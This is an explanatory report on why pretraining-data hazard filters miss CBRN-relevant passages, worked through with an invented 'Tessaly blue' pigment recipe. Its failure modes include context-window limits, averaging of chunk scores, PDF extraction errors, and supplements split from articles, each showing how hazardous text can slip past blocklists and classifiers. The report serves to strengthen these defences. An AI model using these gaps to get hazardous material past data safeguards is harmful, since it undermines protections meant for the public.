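# How Document Length, Chunking and Format Cause Hazard Classifiers to Miss Content in Pretraining Data

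## How a hazard filter reads a document and where a passage can be missed

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge from *pretraining data*, which is text that developers gather from the web and from collections of books, scientific papers and code. During pretraining, the model predicts the next *token* (a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to make the right token slightly more likely. The text is divided into records called *documents*. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used about 500 billion tokens of web text in some 410 million documents for a research model of modest size. That is too much for people to read, so developers must rely on software to find the text they want to keep out.

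Some developers want pretraining data to exclude text that would help a person build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered certain harmful CBRN data during the pretraining of two models whose weights it published. The reason to filter this early is that training a finished model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the knowledge in its weights. Anyone who holds the weights can then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on text of their own choosing, until it stops refusing. *Deep Ignorance*, an article from the research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that does not know how to build a bomb, which is of little use to an attacker even if it never refuses.

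Studies differ on how long a filtered model stays ignorant of the removed content. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text and found them still well behind an unfiltered model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, then restored the lost performance with about $80 of computing time. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text from the data of a one-billion-parameter model and needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to bring its prediction error on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different measures and one used protein sequences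 rather than text. The UK government's AI Security Institute still ranks stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for models with public weights, and its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing such models. In those cases, a gap in the filter also undermines the decision to release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that bad data curation may only become apparent at the end of a long training run, when fixing it means training again from scratch.

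### Scores, thresholds and errors

A hazard filter relies on a *hazard classifier*, a model that reads text and returns a *score* for how likely the text is to contain the hazardous knowledge. The developer picks a *threshold* and removes text that scores above it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried classifiers ranging from a search for dangerous names to a large language model with written instructions. They chose a small fine-tuned model because the large one cost too much to run over a whole corpus. The small models that are cheap enough for this work often have a short *context window*, the largest number of tokens a model can read at once.

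Three rates describe how well a filter works. Suppose a corpus holds a million documents, a thousand of them hazardous, and the filter flags 10,900 documents, 900 of them hazardous.

- *Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous: 900 of 10,900, or about 8%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless documents that the filter wrongly flags: 10,000 of 999,000, or about 1%.

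The example shows why a filter can have a low false positive rate and still have poor precision. Hazardous documents are so rare that if the filter wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless documents, those false positives far outnumber the hazardous documents it catches. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also flags more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes this as a choice between keeping some dangerous content and discarding data that the model could have used to learn general abilities.

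A classifier's scores can be unreliable near its threshold. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a classifier that rates the severity of harmful text from 0 to 5 and counts documents scoring 3 or above as harmful. These made up 4.7% of all documents. On a second annotation, 85% of the documents that had scored 3 received a lower score. If the second annotation is right, those documents should not have been counted as harmful.

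Recall is harder to measure than precision, because a developer can inspect what a filter flagged but has no list of what it missed. A recall figure covers only the hazardous items in its test set. O'Brien and colleagues report 98% recall and 44% precision for the keyword search that is the first stage of their filter. But part of the test set was web documents that the same search had already selected, so it could not miss any hazardous document among them. Document-level recall also ignores length, since a two-page protocol and a book with one hazardous paragraph each count as one item.

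### One document, from file to verdict

Suppose a scientific paper about how old roof tiles weather consists of a 9,000-token article followed by a 21,000-token supplement of sampling notes, tables and laboratory methods. A 400-token recipe for firing an invented pigment called Tessaly blue begins at token 22,000, well inside the supplement. The recipe stands in for hazardous knowledge that the filter is meant to keep out of the training data, and everything else in the paper is harmless. The recipe makes up 1.3% of the document's 30,000 tokens.

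**Extraction.** The paper starts as a PDF, which *text extraction* converts to plain text. Every later stage works only from that text, so none can recover what extraction drops or scrambles. In this example, extraction works well, and the article and its supplement end up in one record.

**Blocklist.** Many filters first search for listed terms, which takes little compute, and pass a document to the classifier only if it contains enough of them. O'Brien and colleagues required two matches from a list of about 6,000 terms, and nearly 92% of their web documents went into the training data without being classified. The search covers the whole document, so "Tessaly blue" counts the same at token 22,000 as in the title. But it matches only the listed wording, so if the supplement always calls the pigment "compound 4", the paper never reaches the classifier.

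**Chunking.** Assume that the paper has enough matches to reach the classifier. The paper is 30,000 tokens long and the classifier's window is 8,192, so the filter cuts the paper into *chunks*, which the classifier scores separately. Cutting from the first token gives three full chunks and a last one of 5,424 tokens. The recipe is in the third chunk and makes up about 5% of its text.

**Scoring and aggregation.** The classifier returns one score per chunk, say 0.02, 0.03, 0.71 and 0.02. An *aggregation rule* combines the scores into one decision about the paper. Under the *any-chunk rule*, which O'Brien and colleagues used, the highest score decides, so with a threshold of 0.5 the filter drops the paper. Averaging the scores gives 0.195, so the filter keeps it. The classifier scored the hazardous chunk correctly, but the three harmless chunks pulled the average below the threshold.

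**Removal.** Dropping the whole document discards 75 tokens for every token of the recipe. A developer can instead remove only the flagged chunk, or only the hazardous tokens, as Rathi and Radford (2026) do in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

### What the filter reads and what the model trains on

Each of these stages can lose the recipe, but only some of the losses lead to the language model training on it. Comparing the text the filter read with the text the model trains on if the filter keeps the document shows which losses do.

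| Who reads the recipe | How it could happen with the tile paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and model | The classifier scores all four chunks, and training would use all 30,000 tokens | The filter has a fair chance to catch it |
| Neither | Extraction loses the supplement before the filter runs | No leak, though the corpus loses 21,000 tokens |
| Filter only | The classifier scores everything, but a later step trims each document to its first 10,000 tokens | No leak, though the filter may drop the article over text that training would never have used |
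| Model only | The classifier reads the first 8,192 tokens, and training uses all 30,000 | The recipe enters the training data unread |

Text lost before it reaches either the classifier or the model being trained reduces what the model can learn but poses no danger, unless the same supplement enters the data from another website as a separate record. The dangerous case is the last row, where the classifier reads 27% of the paper. It stops before the end of the article and never reaches the recipe, some 13,800 tokens further on, and its score of 0.02 is correct for what it read. A better classifier given the same text would return the same score. A lower threshold would catch the paper only by also discarding many documents with harmless openings.

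A language model with a short context window can train on every token of a long document, while a classifier with a window four times as large misses most of the document if the filter calls the classifier only once. O'Brien and colleagues trained their language model on sequences of 2,048 tokens, a quarter of their classifier's window. A training pipeline can split a long document into a series of such sequences. If it cuts the tile paper from the first token, it gets fifteen sequences, and the eleventh contains the whole recipe.

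Ordinary tools can easily leave text unread. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) describes a test in which a small toxicity classifier with a 512-token limit was run on answers from biology assistants. Of the 1,736 inputs, 1,042 reached the limit and were cut off there, though these were chatbot exchanges, far shorter than a scientific paper with a supplement. The classifier also failed to separate benign from dual-use biology, but truncation cannot fully explain that failure because the classifier was built to detect toxic language.

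A classifier can also miss a passage that it reads. If text extraction merges two columns line by line, the firing instructions for Tessaly blue alternate with fragments of a table about roof pitch, and a classifier that learned from clean papers may score the mixture as harmless. The language model then trains on the same mixture. A filter's *blind spot* is therefore any text that the model trains on and that the filter either did not read or read in a form it could not recognise.

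The second part matters only if the model can learn from text the classifier could not read. Rathi and Radford cite an older finding that suggests it can. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, some of which contained a stray sentence of French, and users could later get it to produce basic French. The finding shows that a model can learn from short runs of tokens surrounded by other material, but those French sentences were intact, so it is only indirect evidence about scrambled text.

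### Hazard, topic and quality

Developers sorted pretraining data by topic and quality long before they looked for hazards, and they may want to reuse the same tools. *FLUX* (2026) describes a typical quality filter, in which a classifier that needs very little compute scores each document as a whole and the pipeline keeps those above a threshold. This design suits quality filtering because quality is usually similar throughout a document, and misjudging one page in a hundred has almost no effect on the model.

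The same is true of topic, since any 512 tokens of the tile paper show that it is about building ceramics. But a filter that reads one random 512-token stretch of the paper's 30,000 tokens has only about a 3% chance of reading any of the recipe, and about a 0.4% chance of reading all of it. Rathi and Radford note that earlier work on data cleaning often found unwanted tokens in otherwise benign documents, like the tile paper.

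Published filtering experiments mostly avoid this difficulty. Researchers rarely train on truly dangerous material, so they use a *proxy domain*, a safer subject that they treat as if it were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues used published dual-use biology (research with both beneficial and harmful applications), and Rathi and Radford used medicine. A virology paper discusses virology on nearly every page, so a classifier can often recognise it from whichever part it reads. Good results on such a proxy are weak evidence that the same filter would catch a 400-token hazardous passage in a supplement.

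One way to catch these passages is to filter by topic and remove whole fields. *Open Technical Problems* gives this some support, interpreting the research so far as showing that filtering entire scientific domains produces durable safeguards, while filtering niche scientific topics does not. But this approach also removes useful science, and it misses hazardous passages in documents about other subjects. A filter that removed all of pigment chemistry would still keep the tile paper, because nearly 99% of it is about roofs.

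## Extracting text from PDFs and scanned papers

In the worked example, the tile paper came through text extraction intact. Real papers often do not, because a PDF records how a page looks and usually very little about how its text should read. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which explains how the AI company built a corpus of about three trillion tokens from PDFs, describes the format as a set of commands for drawing characters and lines at given points on the page. The file may not mark where a word ends, where a paragraph begins or which column comes first, so extraction software has to guess from clues such as the distance between characters and the size of the type.

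Some PDFs also contain metadata, embedded files, annotations, and tags that label headings and paragraphs. The PDF Association, an industry body for the format, criticised the Hugging Face account for leaving these out. Software that reads only the page text loses this information. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents*, a 2026 comparison of extraction tools, found that a popular PDF reader extracted 24% of the web addresses in a set of papers when it read only the text, and 81% when it also read the annotations.

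A scanned paper may be a series of photographs with no text in the file. *AdaParse* (2025) notes that some authors deliberately scramble the embedded text to block extraction. It also notes that some scans contain a hidden layer of text produced by poor *optical character recognition* (OCR), software that recognises letters in an image. A program that copies this hidden layer also copies its mistakes.

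### Files cut off before extraction begins

Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive is a major source of pretraining data, keeps only the first part of any file above a size limit. The limit was 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since. Web pages rarely reach it, but PDFs often do because they contain fonts and photographs. Nagel and Vaughan of Common Crawl reported that the share of truncated PDFs fell from 25.7% to 6.8% in the first archive made under the new limit.

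Those percentages count documents, and they understate the lost text because large PDFs tend to be long. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl. Other researchers had later downloaded the complete files. The 1 MiB limit had truncated 23% of the documents, and those held 63% of the text.

Foppiano then cut the complete files at 1 MiB again to see how much text software could recover from the fragments. PyMuPDF, a widely used PDF reader, recovered 11.4% of the text, and another reader, PDFium, recovered 1.4%. Software needs an index to find each page of a PDF, and the index is usually at the end of the file, so truncation removes it. PyMuPDF rebuilds the index and opened 98.9% of the fragments, but 72.4% of them gave no text because the page contents were past the cut. A developer who only counted how many files opened would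 see almost no problem with PyMuPDF. PDFium failed to open 96.7% of the fragments.

The 5 MiB limit would truncate 6% of the documents in the same collection, and these documents contain 30% of its text. Foppiano calculated this from the sizes of files collected in 2021, so the share in a current crawl may differ.

Text beyond the cut reaches neither the classifier nor the language model, so the cut itself doesn't let hazardous text past the filter. But if photographs bring the tile paper's PDF to 3 MiB, a crawl from before March 2025 would probably yield none of its text, while a later crawl would yield all of it, including the recipe for Tessaly blue. Newer crawls therefore contain long documents that the old limit accidentally excluded, and a filter that did well on older data has had less exposure to them.

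Developers can also download the truncated files again. Hugging Face tried this for 303 million files, retrieved 162 million and kept the 137 million that proved to be PDFs. This restores many of the longest documents, in which a short hazardous passage is easiest to miss. In Foppiano's collection, documents of more than 50 pages were 5% of the total and held 54% of the text. But if a developer scores only the truncated files and then trains on the complete ones, the model trains on text that the filter never scored.

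### Four ways of reading a page

Developers can choose from four kinds of extraction software. The prices in the table come from *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (Foppiano, Khamassi and Gupta, 2026), which tested several systems on 4,521 biomedical and materials-science papers. The time per page comes from Hugging Face.

| Method | How it works | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded-text reader, such as PyMuPDF | Copies the characters stored in the file and guesses the layout from their positions | About 0.0045 seconds per page, without a GPU | No text from scans; confused columns, tables and formulas |
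| Layout parser, such as GROBID or Docling | Labels each part of the page as body text, table, header and so on, then joins up the body text | $205–272 per million papers for GROBID; $3,090–3,645 for Docling | Figures and tables that leak into paragraphs; wrong spaces around symbols |
| Traditional OCR, such as Tesseract | Finds the lines of text in an image of the page and recognises their characters | Has to process an image of every page | Misread letters, especially on worn pages |
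| Vision-language model, such as olmOCR | A language model that accepts images writes out the text it finds on the page | $11,050–12,823 per million papers for olmOCR | Skipped passages, invented text and plausible wrong words |

GROBID is the standard tool for extracting text from academic papers. It first divides a document into zones such as the body, the bibliography and the running headers. It then labels each token of the body as part of a paragraph, heading, figure, table or equation. Several large open collections of papers, including S2ORC, consist of GROBID's output. Researchers built the pretraining corpus peS2o from S2ORC.

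GROBID extracts text less reliably from pages with many figures and tables. Foppiano and colleagues added a small model that finds figures and tables on the page image, so GROBID can keep them out of the running text. This raised the share of paragraphs recovered from the materials-science papers from 83% to 92%. Without the model, GROBID lost or mangled about one paragraph in six, and corpora that rely on GROBID may have similar gaps.

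Hugging Face combined two methods because it could not afford to run a vision-language model on every file. It trained a small classifier to look at eight random pages of each PDF and predict whether the file needed OCR. Files predicted to need it went to RolmOCR, a vision-language model, and the rest went to Docling. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.71 for files that needed OCR, so it made a fair number of mistakes. If it sends a scanned paper to Docling, the output may be blank or contain only the poor-quality text hidden in the scan.

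### Errors that damage text without removing it

Damaged text is more dangerous than missing text, because the model may learn from a passage that the classifier could not recognise. But damage can also leave the subject of a passage clear while spoiling the details that make it useful.

**Merged columns.** Suppose the recipe for Tessaly blue stands beside some notes on the weather:

| Left column | Right column |
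|---|---|
| Grind the blue frit to a fine | Rain was heaviest at the coastal |
| powder and mix it with water. | site, where moss covered most |
| Fire at 940 °C for two hours. | of the north-facing roofs. |

Software that reads straight across a two-column page produces text like "Grind the blue frit to a fine Rain was heaviest at the coastal powder and mix it with water". Every word is correct, so a search for garbled words finds nothing wrong. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports a manual check of ten OCR documents that its garble detector had passed. Three were two-column pages with interleaved lines.

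When text extraction merges a page's columns, a blocklist can still find a term that fits on one line, but it misses a two-word term that breaks across lines. The classifier may also miss a recipe whose lines are interleaved with the other column, even though a model trained on the text can still learn some of its steps.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" suggests that models learn from text whose columns were merged. It has no scientific meaning, yet it became known as a sign of AI-generated text. ZME Science, a science news site, traces it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. In one, "vegetative" was in one column and "electron microscopy" in the next, and OCR software joined them. The site adds that the phrase also arose separately in a different context, so merged columns may not be its only source. Outsiders also cannot easily check which copies of the papers a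 commercial model trained on. Even if the explanation is right, it shows only that a model learned a three-word phrase, which is much easier than learning a procedure from scattered lines.

**Broken hyphenation and spacing.** Extraction software must determine whether a hyphen at a line break belongs to the word, and where the spaces go, since a PDF may represent a space only as a gap between characters. In Foppiano and colleagues' test on materials-science papers, their improved version of GROBID had a word error rate of 10.5%, compared with 5.9% for the vision-language model dots.ocr. The character error rates were almost the same, at 6.1% and 5.7%. Foppiano and colleagues conclude that the extra word errors came from misplaced word boundaries, such as wrong spaces around formulas and units, and hyphens left inside words.

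A blocklist that contains "Tessaly blue" will not match "Tes- saly blue" or "Tessalyblue", so the filter can miss a passage that a language model could probably still understand. This error matters most when a document has few matches. Under the two-match rule that O'Brien and colleagues used, a paper with exactly two matches would skip the classifier if a stray hyphen broke one of them. A simple fix is to run the search on a copy of the text with line-end hyphens and spaces removed.

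**Headers inside sentences.** If a sentence runs from one page to the next, the journal's name and a page number can end up in the middle of it. Hugging Face removed such lines by comparing the top and bottom of every page and deleting repeated text. Recent extraction models also leave out most headers. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) reports that its model passed 96.1% of tests for unwanted headers and footers.

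A stray header rarely causes the filter or the model to miss a passage, because both can handle the interruption. The order of filtering and clean-up matters more. Clean-up should come first, because otherwise the filter scores a different text from the one the model trains on.

**Lost symbols, numbers and units.** A procedure may not work if the extracted text is missing a single minus sign, percentage or unit. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows a parser that left out one label and its 25% weighting while keeping the labels on either side. If a parser makes the same kind of error on a document about Tessaly blue, the text still describes how to fire a pigment but no longer gives the right temperature or proportions.

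When extraction drops the numbers from a hazardous passage, the classifier can still recognise the passage from the surrounding words, but a model trained on it learns a recipe that does not work. That copy of the paper is therefore less dangerous, though the model may learn the correct numbers from another copy.

**Misread scans.** Traditional OCR mistakes one letter for another. *Cleaning Dirty Books* (2021) gives examples such as "tlie" for "the" and "seck" for "seek". *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of old Polish text, estimates how common such errors are by counting suspicious words, such as long words without a vowel or words with a digit attached. These made up 1.83% of the words in scanned documents and 0.26% in carefully transcribed ones, which suggests that OCR damaged about 1.6% of the scanned words. The true rate is probably higher, since this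 method cannot detect a misreading that produces another real word.

At that rate, a 400-token recipe of roughly 300 words would contain about five damaged words. The blocklist could miss a term if it were one of those words, but a classifier would still have nearly all of the text to work with. Light damage therefore mainly affects the blocklist, while heavy damage can make a passage useless to both the classifier and the model.

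Developers have little reason to remove badly damaged documents. Hugging Face trained a classifier to rate extraction quality and tried removing the 64% of documents that scored below a threshold. Models trained on the rest did about as well on its benchmarks as models trained on everything. Damage is also hard to detect. The garble detector for *Agaram 2.5B* flagged 29% of a collection of readable classical Tamil texts because it had learned its vocabulary from modern web pages.

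For hazard filtering, finding the damaged parts of documents may be more useful than discarding whole documents. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a small model that marks the individual tokens most likely to be OCR errors. A developer could use it to choose which pages to extract again before running the hazard classifier. The drawback is the compute required, since the model has to process every token.

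### Skipped and invented text

Vision-language models make fewer spelling mistakes than traditional OCR, but their errors are harder to notice. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of software on 175 pages of microfilmed documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median character error rate of 1.7% but an average of 11.2%, because it transcribed most pages almost perfectly and failed badly on a few.

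Some models skipped large parts of a page. Others began well, then repeated the same few tokens until they stopped. In both cases the missing text never reaches the corpus, so the filter can't screen it and the pretrained model can't learn from it.

Some models also replaced words with others that fitted the sentence but did not appear on the page. Gardella and colleagues point out that names and dates are especially prone to this, because the surrounding words do little to determine them. This is a problem for blocklists, which consist largely of rare names. If a model writes "Thessaly blue" for "Tessaly blue", the search misses the recipe, but its instructions remain fully readable to the language model. A garble detector would not help, since the sentence contains only real words. A classifier that reads the passage may still recognise the procedure.

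Invented text adds material that was never in the document, though it does not hide anything. Hugging Face found that RolmOCR wrote fluent paragraphs for about 0.1% of pages, which were blank or contained only pictures, and used a second model to find and delete them. Poznanski and colleagues traced the same fault in their own model to a bug that had kept blank pages out of its training data. Older tools can be much less reliable. *An AI-ready, Polarized Electron-Positron Collision Dataset*, a 2026 paper on digitising a physics archive, reports that the extraction model Nougat got stuck in loops or invented standard phrases in about 40% of a sample of scanned documents.

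The filter needs to score the same extracted text that the model is trained on, because extraction tools can produce very different output. The same physics project ran four tools on its scans, and the average output ranged from 2,151 tokens per document with Docling to 4,283 with a commercial Microsoft service. Some of the extra tokens may be errors, but some are probably text that Docling missed. If a developer scored the Docling version and trained on the longer one, the model could learn from unscored passages. The same can happen when a developer re-extracts a corpus with better software and keeps the old hazard scores.

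### What extraction benchmarks measure

The best-known benchmark is OmniDocBench. Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages of various kinds. According to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), it compares the extracted text, formulas, tables and reading order with a correct version. The overall score averages the text, formula and table scores and leaves out reading order. The leading systems now score almost the same, with 96.87 out of 100 for TeleOCR and 96.83 for Xiaomi's model, according to the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi's model scored 87.94 on a companion test, Wild-OmniDocBench.

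Scores this high may mostly reflect easy pages. *FinixDoc* (2026) describes the previous version, 1.5, as testing relatively clean pages that began as digital files. *WeVisDoc* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in that version's reference answers for 2,580 of 21,353 content blocks.

Models score lower on newer benchmarks such as PureDocBench, which *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* introduces. It has 1,475 artificial pages in three versions: clean, digitally degraded, and photographed or shared in realistic ways. Across the 58 models tested, all released by September 2026, the mean score was 63.84, and the best average score was 79.69, from GLM-5.3-Flash. On average, models scored 3.3 points lower on the digitally degraded pages than on the clean ones, and 11.6 points lower on the realistic ones. Scanned papers are probably closer to the digitally degraded pages, which imitate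 ageing and photocopying.

PureDocBench also shows why a filter builder should check reading-order scores separately. GLM-5.3-Flash had the best overall average but scored only 60.4 for reading order, while TeleOCR scored 75.1. A developer worried about merged columns might reasonably prefer TeleOCR.

*Dr. DocBench* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) tests models on 4,514 book pages, chosen because existing parsers disagreed on them. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 61.94. Nearly every model had difficulty with reference books, and medical books were among the worst subjects for several. The models would score higher on ordinary pages, but the results also show that extraction is least reliable on dense technical material, where hazardous passages are more likely to appear than in novels.

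olmOCR-Bench comes closest to testing what a hazard filter needs. It uses more than 7,000 pass-or-fail tests, such as whether a certain phrase appears or whether one sentence comes before another, instead of measuring how similar two texts are. In the October 2025 results from Poznanski and colleagues, olmOCR 2 passed 83.7% of the tests on pages with several columns but only 47.7% on old scans, where the best system in the comparison passed 50.4%.

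Even these tests do not measure how often a parser damages the hazardous paragraph in a document. Most benchmark scores average over all the text on a page, so misreading a single name barely lowers a parser's score, even though that name may be the only one the blocklist would have matched.

### How well classifiers read damaged text

Older research suggests that topic classifiers tolerate damaged text well. *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (2018) describes a 2007 experiment that added artificial spelling and speech-recognition errors to documents. The classifiers lost little or no accuracy, even with 40% noise. A document contains many words that point to its topic, so a classifier can still identify the topic when some of them are damaged.

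A hazardous passage may contain only a few such words, so a closer comparison is a classifier that has to understand how particular terms relate to one another. *Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) tested classifiers that identify relationships between concepts in scientific text, such as one thing being part of another. The best classifier tolerated about 10% noise for most relationships, but became noticeably worse as the noise increased further. It had trouble with the "part of" relationship even at low noise.

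Neither study tested a hazard classifier, and no published experiment appears to have compared a hazard classifier's recall on extracted text with its recall on clean copies of the same documents. Such a test is possible because some publishers release papers in both PDF and XML, a format that marks paragraphs and headings. Until someone runs it, recall measured on clean web pages is weak evidence of how well the same filter performs on scanned papers.

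## Keeping tables, footnotes, supplementary files and code with their article

A classifier may fail to recognise a hazardous passage even when text extraction copies it perfectly. Tables, footnotes, supplementary files and code often don't name their subject, because their authors expect readers to have the rest of the article. Once a pipeline separates them from the article, the classifier has to score text whose topic is named in another chunk, in another record or nowhere in the corpus.

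Separating a table or other part from its article also makes the text less useful to the language model, and sometimes removes the danger. For example, a model learns nothing about pigments from a list of numbers without headings. The risk is greatest when a part contains complete instructions and lacks only a name or title, because a model can learn the instructions while the classifier has little evidence of what they are for.

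### What each format loses

Suppose the supplement to the tile paper contains a table with the caption "Firing schedule for Tessaly blue":

| Mix | Blue frit (g) | Clay (g) | Peak (°C) | Hold (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 900 | 90 |
| B | 55 | 45 | 940 | 120 |

Software that drops a table's caption and header row produces "A 40 60 900 90 B 55 45 940 120", which is useless to both the classifier and the model. If the software drops only the caption, the model still gets the proportions, temperatures and times, but the classifier gets what looks like an ordinary pottery table. If the software keeps the caption but drops the table, the result can be a false positive, because the filter may remove the article for its caption when the numbers are already gone.

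A footnote usually stays in the same record as its article, so moving it to the end does not change the number of blocklist matches, but it does change the text the classifier reads around it. For example, researchers might write in the main text only that they fired replica tiles in the usual way, and put the temperature and timing in a footnote. At the end of the record, that footnote sits among references and acknowledgements, possibly in a different chunk from the sentence it explains.

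Supplements are more worrying because they can contain pages of complete instructions. The tile paper's article might identify "compound 4" as Tessaly blue once, while the supplement uses only "compound 4". If the supplement is stored as a separate record, it has no title, abstract or definition of "compound 4".

Code has the same problem when a corpus stores each file separately. A script that heats a kiln to 940 °C and holds it there for 120 minutes could be for any pottery if only the project's README mentions Tessaly blue. Even if the name is in the script, it may appear as "tessaly_blue", which a search for "Tessaly blue" won't match unless the search treats underscores as spaces.

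### What extraction tools and archives keep

Trafilatura is an open-source library that extracts the main text from web pages. According to Trafilatura's *Python usage*, it keeps tables and reader comments by default, but the suggested settings for faster processing turn both off. A developer with billions of pages to process has reason to choose the faster settings.

According to its source code, Trafilatura labels header cells as headers, though the labels may not survive in plain-text output. It stops processing a table when it reaches another table nested inside it, so some rows can go missing. It copies code blocks whole.

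Whether notes and captions are kept depends on how the website's designer named the parts of the page. One common set of rules for finding the main text ignores blocks with names like "supplemental", "legends" or "footer" unless the name also suggests main content. It also gives blocks named "footnote" a lower score.

Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019) built *S2ORC*, a collection of scientific papers. In the papers they extracted from PDFs, they removed table contents, equations, headers and footers from the body text and extracted captions separately. For 1.5 million papers they also processed the LaTeX source, the files used to typeset a paper, and that version keeps the tables. The same paper can therefore exist with and without its tables, and a hazard score for one version may be wrong for the other. S2ORC has since grown to 15.7 million papers, according to *Large-scale dataset of automatically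 classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026).

*peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC)* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023) describes how S2ORC was prepared for language models. Soldaini and Lo kept section headings and paragraphs and removed figures, tables and references. They required each full paper to have a title, an abstract, at least 500 words and at least five paragraphs. A supplement stored separately has no abstract, so it should fail this test. They also deleted sections of extremely improbable words, which probably removes some strings of numbers and symbols along with garbled text.

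PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine, stores supplements as separate files. An earlier version of its *FTP Service* page offered bulk downloads of only the XML or plain text of articles, and supplements came only in single-article packages. PubMed Central finished replacing that system in August 2026. Its *Cloud Service* page now lists, for each article, the metadata, XML and plain text, plus the PDF, media files and supplements where available. The service does not distribute supplements for author manuscripts without a Creative Commons licence.

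A developer who downloads only the plain text of articles doesn't get their supplements. The supplements can still enter the corpus, because publishers put many of them online as PDFs. A web crawler collects such a PDF as a separate document, and its web address may be the only thing that connects it to the article.

### How much information sits in supplements

Wei, Leaman and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR-SMART expands access to supplementary materials for research transparency*, found that 27% of full-length articles in PubMed Central had supplementary files, as did 40% of those published in 2023. Gobeill, Caucheteur and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the potential of PubMed Central supplementary data files*, put the share at around 80% for the 2020s. Images probably account for much of the gap. JPG files made up almost half of the supplementary files that Gobeill and colleagues counted,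 while images, video and audio together made up only 8% of the files in the FAIR-SMART study.

In a random sample of 10,000 articles, Wei and colleagues found that the tables in supplements took up 142 times as many bytes as the tables in the articles. Data on gene and protein activity accounted for nearly 60% of that volume.

Some information appears only in an article's tables or supplementary files. Gobeill and colleagues searched for accession numbers, the codes that identify entries in biological databases, and found 97% of them only in supplements. *Literature mining of genetic variants for curation* (2014) looked at only eight articles with tables, and in four of them a table listed genetic mutations that a search of the abstract and text did not find.

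These studies measured data, but a hazard filter is mainly meant to catch methods. Both 2025 papers describe supplements as a common place for detailed protocols, but neither reports what share of method detail is there. Byte counts are a poor substitute for that figure, because a 400-token recipe takes up far less space than a spreadsheet of gene measurements.

File type is a better clue. Wei and colleagues found that Excel and plain-text files made up 97% of the volume of text in supplements, although PDF and Word files were more numerous. In Gobeill and colleagues' collection, the average supplementary PDF had about 17,000 characters and the average Word file about 8,200. At roughly four characters per token, an average file of either type would fit in a single 8,192-token window. A developer could therefore use very little compute to score the PDF and Word files, which are the most likely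 to contain written instructions, and treat the spreadsheets separately. Code would need its own check, since authors may supply it as plain text or inside compressed archives, which Gobeill and colleagues had not yet processed.

### How splitting an article defeats a blocklist

Separating an article from its supplement can also keep a hazardous passage from reaching the classifier. Suppose the blocklist contains "Tessaly blue" and "blue frit", and a document goes to the classifier only if it has at least two matches. The article mentions Tessaly blue once, when it defines compound 4, and the supplement mentions only blue frit, once, in the recipe. Each file has one match, so neither reaches the classifier on its own.

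| Record | Blocklist terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article and supplement together, 30,000 tokens | "Tessaly blue" and "blue frit" | Goes to the classifier |
| Article alone, 9,000 tokens | "Tessaly blue" | Enters the training data unread |
| Supplement alone, 21,000 tokens | "blue frit" | Enters the training data unread |

Both cases contain the same words, and the language model trains on all of them. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a stricter filter that used no classifier and dropped every document with two matches. That filter would also keep both halves of the tile paper.

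The supplement holds 70% of the paper's tokens, so if two matches fall at random places in the paper, the chance that both are in the supplement is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. In the other 51% of cases, the supplement would go unread. This includes the 9% of cases where both matches are in the article, so the filter checks only the article, classifies it as harmless and misses the recipe in the supplement.

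With three matches, the supplement goes unread about 22% of the time. The true rates are probably lower, because blocklist terms tend to cluster around the hazardous passage. But many papers have several supplementary files, which leaves fewer matches per file.

Requiring only one match would solve the problem in this example, but it would send many more harmless documents to the classifier. A better fix is to count the matches across all of an article's files and send every file to the classifier if there are at least two.

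### Classifiers trained mostly on prose

Even if a supplement, table or script reaches the classifier, it may look unlike anything the classifier was trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their expert-labelled data was almost entirely scientific papers, and that a classifier trained on it might do worse on other kinds of text.

The team added variety in three ways. A language model rewrote each paper containing the target knowledge as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. The team also added about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, which another language model labeled. It included documents on other subjects, such as law, economics and offensive cybersecurity, as examples of text to keep.

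The web documents probably include some tables and code, but none of these steps was designed to teach the classifier to recognise hazardous content in a spreadsheet, a footnote or a script. If the cybersecurity documents contain source code, the classifier may even have learned to associate code with harmless text.

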